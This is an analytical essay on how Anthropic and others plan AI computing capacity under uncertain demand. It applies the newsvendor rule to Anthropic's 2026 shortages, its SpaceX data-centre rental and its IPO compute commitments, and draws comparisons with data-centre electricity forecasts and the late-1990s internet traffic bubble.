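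On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dario Amodei said he expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to two years. He was much less sure when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow, and thought it could take one year, two, or at a stretch five. Anthropic's annualised revenue had started the year at about $10 billion after growing tenfold a year, and the same growth would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so the company had to decide in advance how much capacity to pay for to support that growth.

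Amodei's capability forecast could be exactly right and Anthropic could still go bankrupt by buying too much computing. Suppose the company had agreed to pay $1 trillion a year for computing from the end of 2027. Its annual revenue would reach only $250 billion by then if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late. Amodei said that even $800 billion would bankrupt the company.

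### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose each unit of unmet need costs the planner s, and each idle unit costs i. Let F be the probability that need won't exceed the current plan. One more unit then saves s with probability 1 − F and wastes i with probability F, so it is worth adding as long as (1 − F)s is greater than Fi. The planner should stop when

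F = s ÷ (s + i)

This is the same as the 1 − C/L rule for buying protection, except that s leaves out the price the planner would have paid for the missing unit anyway.

If each unit of shortfall costs 3 and each unit of idle capacity costs 1, the planner should build to the 75th percentile of forecast need. In the invented example below, the median need is 10 and the 75th percentile is 18.

| Need | Probability | Cost of building 10 | Cost of building 18 | Cost of building 30 |
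|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30% | 2 | 10 | 22 |
| 10 | 25% | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 18 | 25% | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| 30 | 20% | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| Average | | 18.6 | 12.2 | 14.6 |

Building 18 is cheapest on average because it limits the damage when need is high. If need turns out to be 30, the planner who built 18 loses 36 and the one who built to the median loses 60. If need is only 8, they lose 10 and 2. (Each cost is four times the pinball loss at the 75th percentile.)

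Building to the median still costs less 55 percent of the time, so a reviewer who looked at only one year would more often than not criticize the better plan.

The median is the right plan only when a unit of shortfall and an idle unit cost the same. Another forecaster could publish the same median of 10 with a 75th percentile of 11, and this planner should then build 11 instead of 18. Someone who reads only the median can't tell the two forecasts apart. Forecasters who want to help with capacity planning should publish several quantiles, including high ones, because they don't know what a shortfall costs each reader.

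The rule also assumes that every idle unit costs the same, which is false if too many would bankrupt the company. Suppose the company can survive at most six idle units. Need might be only 8, so it could safely build at most 14. Building 14 would raise its average cost from 12.2 to 15.4 in exchange for avoiding the risk of bankruptcy.

A planner who can rent extra capacity at short notice should also build less. If late capacity is always available and costs only 0.5 more per unit than capacity ordered early, each unit of shortfall costs 0.5 instead of 3, and the right plan drops to the 33rd percentile. Amodei described a similar approach in November 2026, saying that Anthropic tries to "err on the low side and buy more on the spot market", according to Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*. This works only if somebody else has spare capacity,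 and AI companies tend to run short at the same time.

### Anthropic's capacity plan

Anthropic needed that spare capacity in the spring of 2026. At its developer conference in May, Amodei said that the company had planned for growth of up to tenfold a year, but that revenue and use had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. He said this was why it had "difficulties with compute". CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* gives the planned range as anything from a little growth to tenfold growth, which many reports shortened to "tenfold growth".

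The company hadn't bought enough capacity for the top of that range, either. In the February interview, Amodei said the company's purchases would cover "pretty strong upside worlds" but not the full tenfold growth. Part of the shortage came from a risk Anthropic had knowingly accepted, so an evaluator shouldn't blame all of it on the forecast.

Some of the harm fell on users, as Anthropic rationed access to Claude, with tighter limits at peak hours for some subscribers to its programming tool, Claude Code. In April it acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure and made the service slower and less reliable. VentureBeat also reports several weeks of poor performance in Claude Code, but Anthropic traced that to three software bugs, so it shouldn't be counted as harm from the forecast. In May, after securing new capacity, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits on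 its paid plans and removed the tighter peak-hour limits.

The new capacity came from Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's SpaceX rented to Anthropic. Musk's own AI company had built more capacity there than its chatbot's users needed, and the surplus made up for Anthropic's shortage. Anthropic later extended the arrangement. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

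That sum includes money Anthropic would have had to spend on capacity in any case. The miss cost it whatever it paid above the price of ordering early, plus the profit it would have made on the sales it lost. Nobody has published either figure.

#### Why an annualised quarter isn't a year

The 80-fold annual growth rate makes Anthropic's miss sound larger than it was. At that rate, demand triples every quarter, while at tenfold annual growth, the top of Anthropic's planning range, it multiplies by about 1.8. After one quarter, demand was therefore about 1.7 times the most Anthropic had planned for, not eight times. A 70 percent excess is still serious when new data centres take a year to come online.

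Some readers took the figure for a forecast, as in Deccan Herald's *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*. Amodei had said he hoped such growth wouldn't continue, and it didn't. The table shows what each quarter's growth would amount to if it lasted a year. The first row isn't strictly comparable with the other two because it comes from Amodei's remark, while they come from quarterly revenue.

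| Quarter of 2026 | Growth over the quarter | The same growth for a year |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 3 times | 80 times |
| Second | 2.45 times | 36 times |
| Third | 1.45 times | 4.4 times |

Annualising quarterly growth raises it to the fourth power, so a small difference in one quarter, or a single good month, can greatly change the result. Comparing the plan with growth over a longer period is a better test. VentureBeat put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) put it at $81 billion by 31 October 2026.

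Steady tenfold growth, the top of Anthropic's planning range, would have produced $61 billion by that date, and steady 80-fold growth about $347 billion. After ten months, revenue was about a third above the tenfold figure. If Anthropic adds $10 billion in each of the last two months, as it did in October, it will finish the year at about 11 times its starting revenue. The top of the range will then have been a good forecast for the year, though badly wrong about the spring.

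An evaluator would also like to know when Anthropic made the forecast, but Amodei didn't say which year's plan he meant. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Most of the capacity available in early 2026 would therefore reflect decisions from late 2024 or early 2025, when annualised revenue was only about $1 billion.

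#### Was it right to buy too little?

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test against the newsvendor rule. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion in revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, or about $4.50 for every dollar spent on serving. If an extra dollar spent on capacity would have earned the same $4.50 when used and been lost when idle, Anthropic should have built to about the 82nd percentile of its demand forecast.

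Amodei's policy of erring low looks wrong by that standard, but the calculation probably overstates the cost of a shortfall. An additional customer may be worth less than the average one, and the shortage may have kept prices up. Anthropic can also move computing from research to customers when demand beats the forecast. Amodei describes this as normal for such a company and says it raises profits. When demand falls short, he says, research gets more capacity and the company loses money. The risk of bankruptcy is another good reason to stay below the 82nd percentile.

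Later results fit his description. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, when capacity was short. In the third quarter, its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion and it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Exame's *Anthropic enfrenta pressão para baixar avaliação de US$ 1,5 trilhão no IPO* (2026). A profit can therefore be a sign that a company underestimated demand. Two quarters are limited evidence, though, and spending may have risen because the company chose to train larger models.

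Anthropic has since committed itself to much more. In September Reuters counted $518 billion of computing commitments over a decade, based on a confidential draft of Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Anthropic would have to pay about 80 percent of this whether or not customers used the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). By November the company's filings showed nearly $901 billion. The two totals cover different things, so not all of the increase is new spending.

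The near-term payments look manageable. About $71 billion is due in the year to September 2027, less than October's annualised revenue, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The forecast matters more for later years. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says about half the total is due by the end of 2030, which works out at roughly $106 billion a year.

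### Electricity and the largest technology firms

Official projections of American data centres' electricity use have been both too high and too low. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that consumption could rise from 61 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2006 to more than 100 by 2011. Servers then became more efficient, and consumption grew far more slowly. In 2016 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres had used 70 terawatt-hours in 2014 and projected 73 for 2020, which proved too low.

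The laboratory's next major report, in December 2024, estimated that consumption rose from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023, partly because of servers built for AI. It projected between 325 and 580 for 2028. It also cut the estimate for 2014 from 70 to 58, which shows that the starting point of such a forecast can itself be a fifth too high.

The 2028 range comes from different assumptions about equipment and how operators will use it, and no probabilities are attached. A utility that wants to build to the 75th percentile therefore has to supply its own probabilities. The two ends of the range differ by 255 terawatt-hours, more than all American data centres used in 2023.

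AI companies' own plans are no easier to use. In February Amodei guessed that the whole industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. Anthropic's committed capacity grows more slowly after 2026. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, puts it at 1.4 gigawatts for 2025, 5 for 2026, 9.5 for 2027 and just over 15 for 2028. A grid operator who applied the industry's tripling to Anthropic from 2026 would expect 45 gigawatts in 2028, about three times what the company has arranged so far, though it may sign more contracts.

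Who pays for unused equipment also affects how much a company should build. If an idle unit costs 1 but households pay 0.4 of that through their electricity bills, the company pays only 0.6. With a shortfall cost of 3, its best plan rises from the 75th to the 83rd percentile, and the public bears part of the extra risk. In June 2026 American energy regulators ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its own data centres. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that the company is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.

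The largest technology firms raised their spending plans twice within a year. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Amazon planned to spend $200 billion that year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, all much more than investors had expected. By the end of July, Amazon had raised its figure to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

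These revisions are weak evidence of which capability forecasts the firms believe. When Amazon announced its February plan, it cited strong demand for its existing services and opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites. It gave no date for any AI capability, and its total covers the whole company, including warehouses. An evaluator can later check whether the demand appeared, but can't use the plan to score any forecast of AGI as right or wrong.

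### Internet traffic in the late 1990s

The best-known example of the opposite error is the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Executives at the telecoms company WorldCom and its internet business, UUNET, promoted this claim, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.5-fold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three years.

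Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, checked the claim against the traffic data they could find. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), they estimated that traffic was roughly doubling every year, or growing eightfold in three years. It had grown at something like the claimed rate only in 1995 and 1996, an unusual period, but people kept repeating the claim afterward, much as some readers did with Anthropic's 80-fold quarter.

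Telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed at the time, and several went bankrupt after 2000. Odlyzko later argued that the false growth rate did a lot to inflate the bubble. It gave investors a reason to believe that any amount of capacity would soon be used, and few asked for measurements.

The overbuilding had other causes, so it's hard to say how much the forecast contributed. A 1996 law had opened American telecoms to new competitors, who could borrow cheaply, and each planned for a large share of the same market. Even an accurate forecast of total traffic wouldn't have prevented overbuilding if their expected shares added up to well over 100 percent. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. Companies misjudged how much new cable the demand required, and better traffic data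 wouldn't have revealed that mistake.

Some of the unused fibre was also a sensible investment. Digging a trench costs much more than adding strands to the cable, so idle strands are cheap, and under the newsvendor rule it makes sense to install enough to meet a high percentile of forecast demand. The rule doesn't justify several companies digging trenches along the same route. AI chips are riskier to overbuy than fibre because they lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a company that buys them three years too early may never get much use from them.

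Coffman and Odlyzko published while companies were still building, so planners with money left to commit had access to better information. Anyone reviewing those companies' later spending could fairly ask why they didn't compare the claim with the traffic on their own networks.

### Forecasts that guide spending and forecasts that justify it

A forecast guides an investment if a different forecast would have led the company to spend a different amount. Companies also quote forecasts to support plans they have already made, often to persuade investors to fund them. The same forecast can be used in both ways. The best evidence that it guided spending is a dated internal plan in which the amount depends on the forecast.

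Anthropic's forecast of a "country of geniuses" within a few years doesn't seem to have set its computing budget. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei in February, argued that anyone who really expected this should buy far more computing capacity. Amodei answered that because the technology would spread slowly through the economy, it justified spending hundreds of billions of dollars but not trillions. His reply is consistent, and it implies that a range of revenue forecasts limited the purchases, while the capability forecast had a less direct influence. If AI reaches the predicted level in 2027, the capability forecast will have been right, but that won't show that Anthropic bought the right amount of capacity.

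Other forecasts serve investors. The prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative effect on the world economy through 2031 will be $22.5 trillion, and adds that this is probably too low. A company couldn't use that estimate to decide how many servers to order, because it doesn't show how much of the benefit AI companies will keep. The valuation that Anthropic sought in the autumn rested partly on its own forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028, which is easy to score.

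The revenue forecast may not be the company's best guess. A company selling shares gains from a high forecast, but it looks good later if it beats a low one. Amodei told investors that Anthropic wants to "underpromise and overdeliver". If actual revenue in 2028 is $300 billion, the forecast will have been far too low, and outsiders won't know whether the company misjudged demand or deliberately forecast less than it expected. The second would be a failure of consistency in Murphy's terms, because the forecast didn't match the company's own judgment.

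The capacity plan provides a rough check on the revenue forecast. Amodei estimated that computing costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, running 15 gigawatts for a full year would cost $150 billion to $225 billion, or most or all of the revenue forecast for 2028. Either computing will be much cheaper than he estimated, most of the capacity will arrive late in the year, or Anthropic privately expects more revenue than it told investors. His estimate was mental arithmetic about the whole industry, so it can't show which explanation is right.

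Contracts that a company can't cancel are better evidence of what it believes than its sales pitches, because it loses money if it is wrong. But a company may sign them to keep capacity from a rival, and if it has sold new stock, the new shareholders bear part of any loss. The capacity it buys will also help produce the capabilities it forecast, as chip makers' plans helped Moore's law hold.
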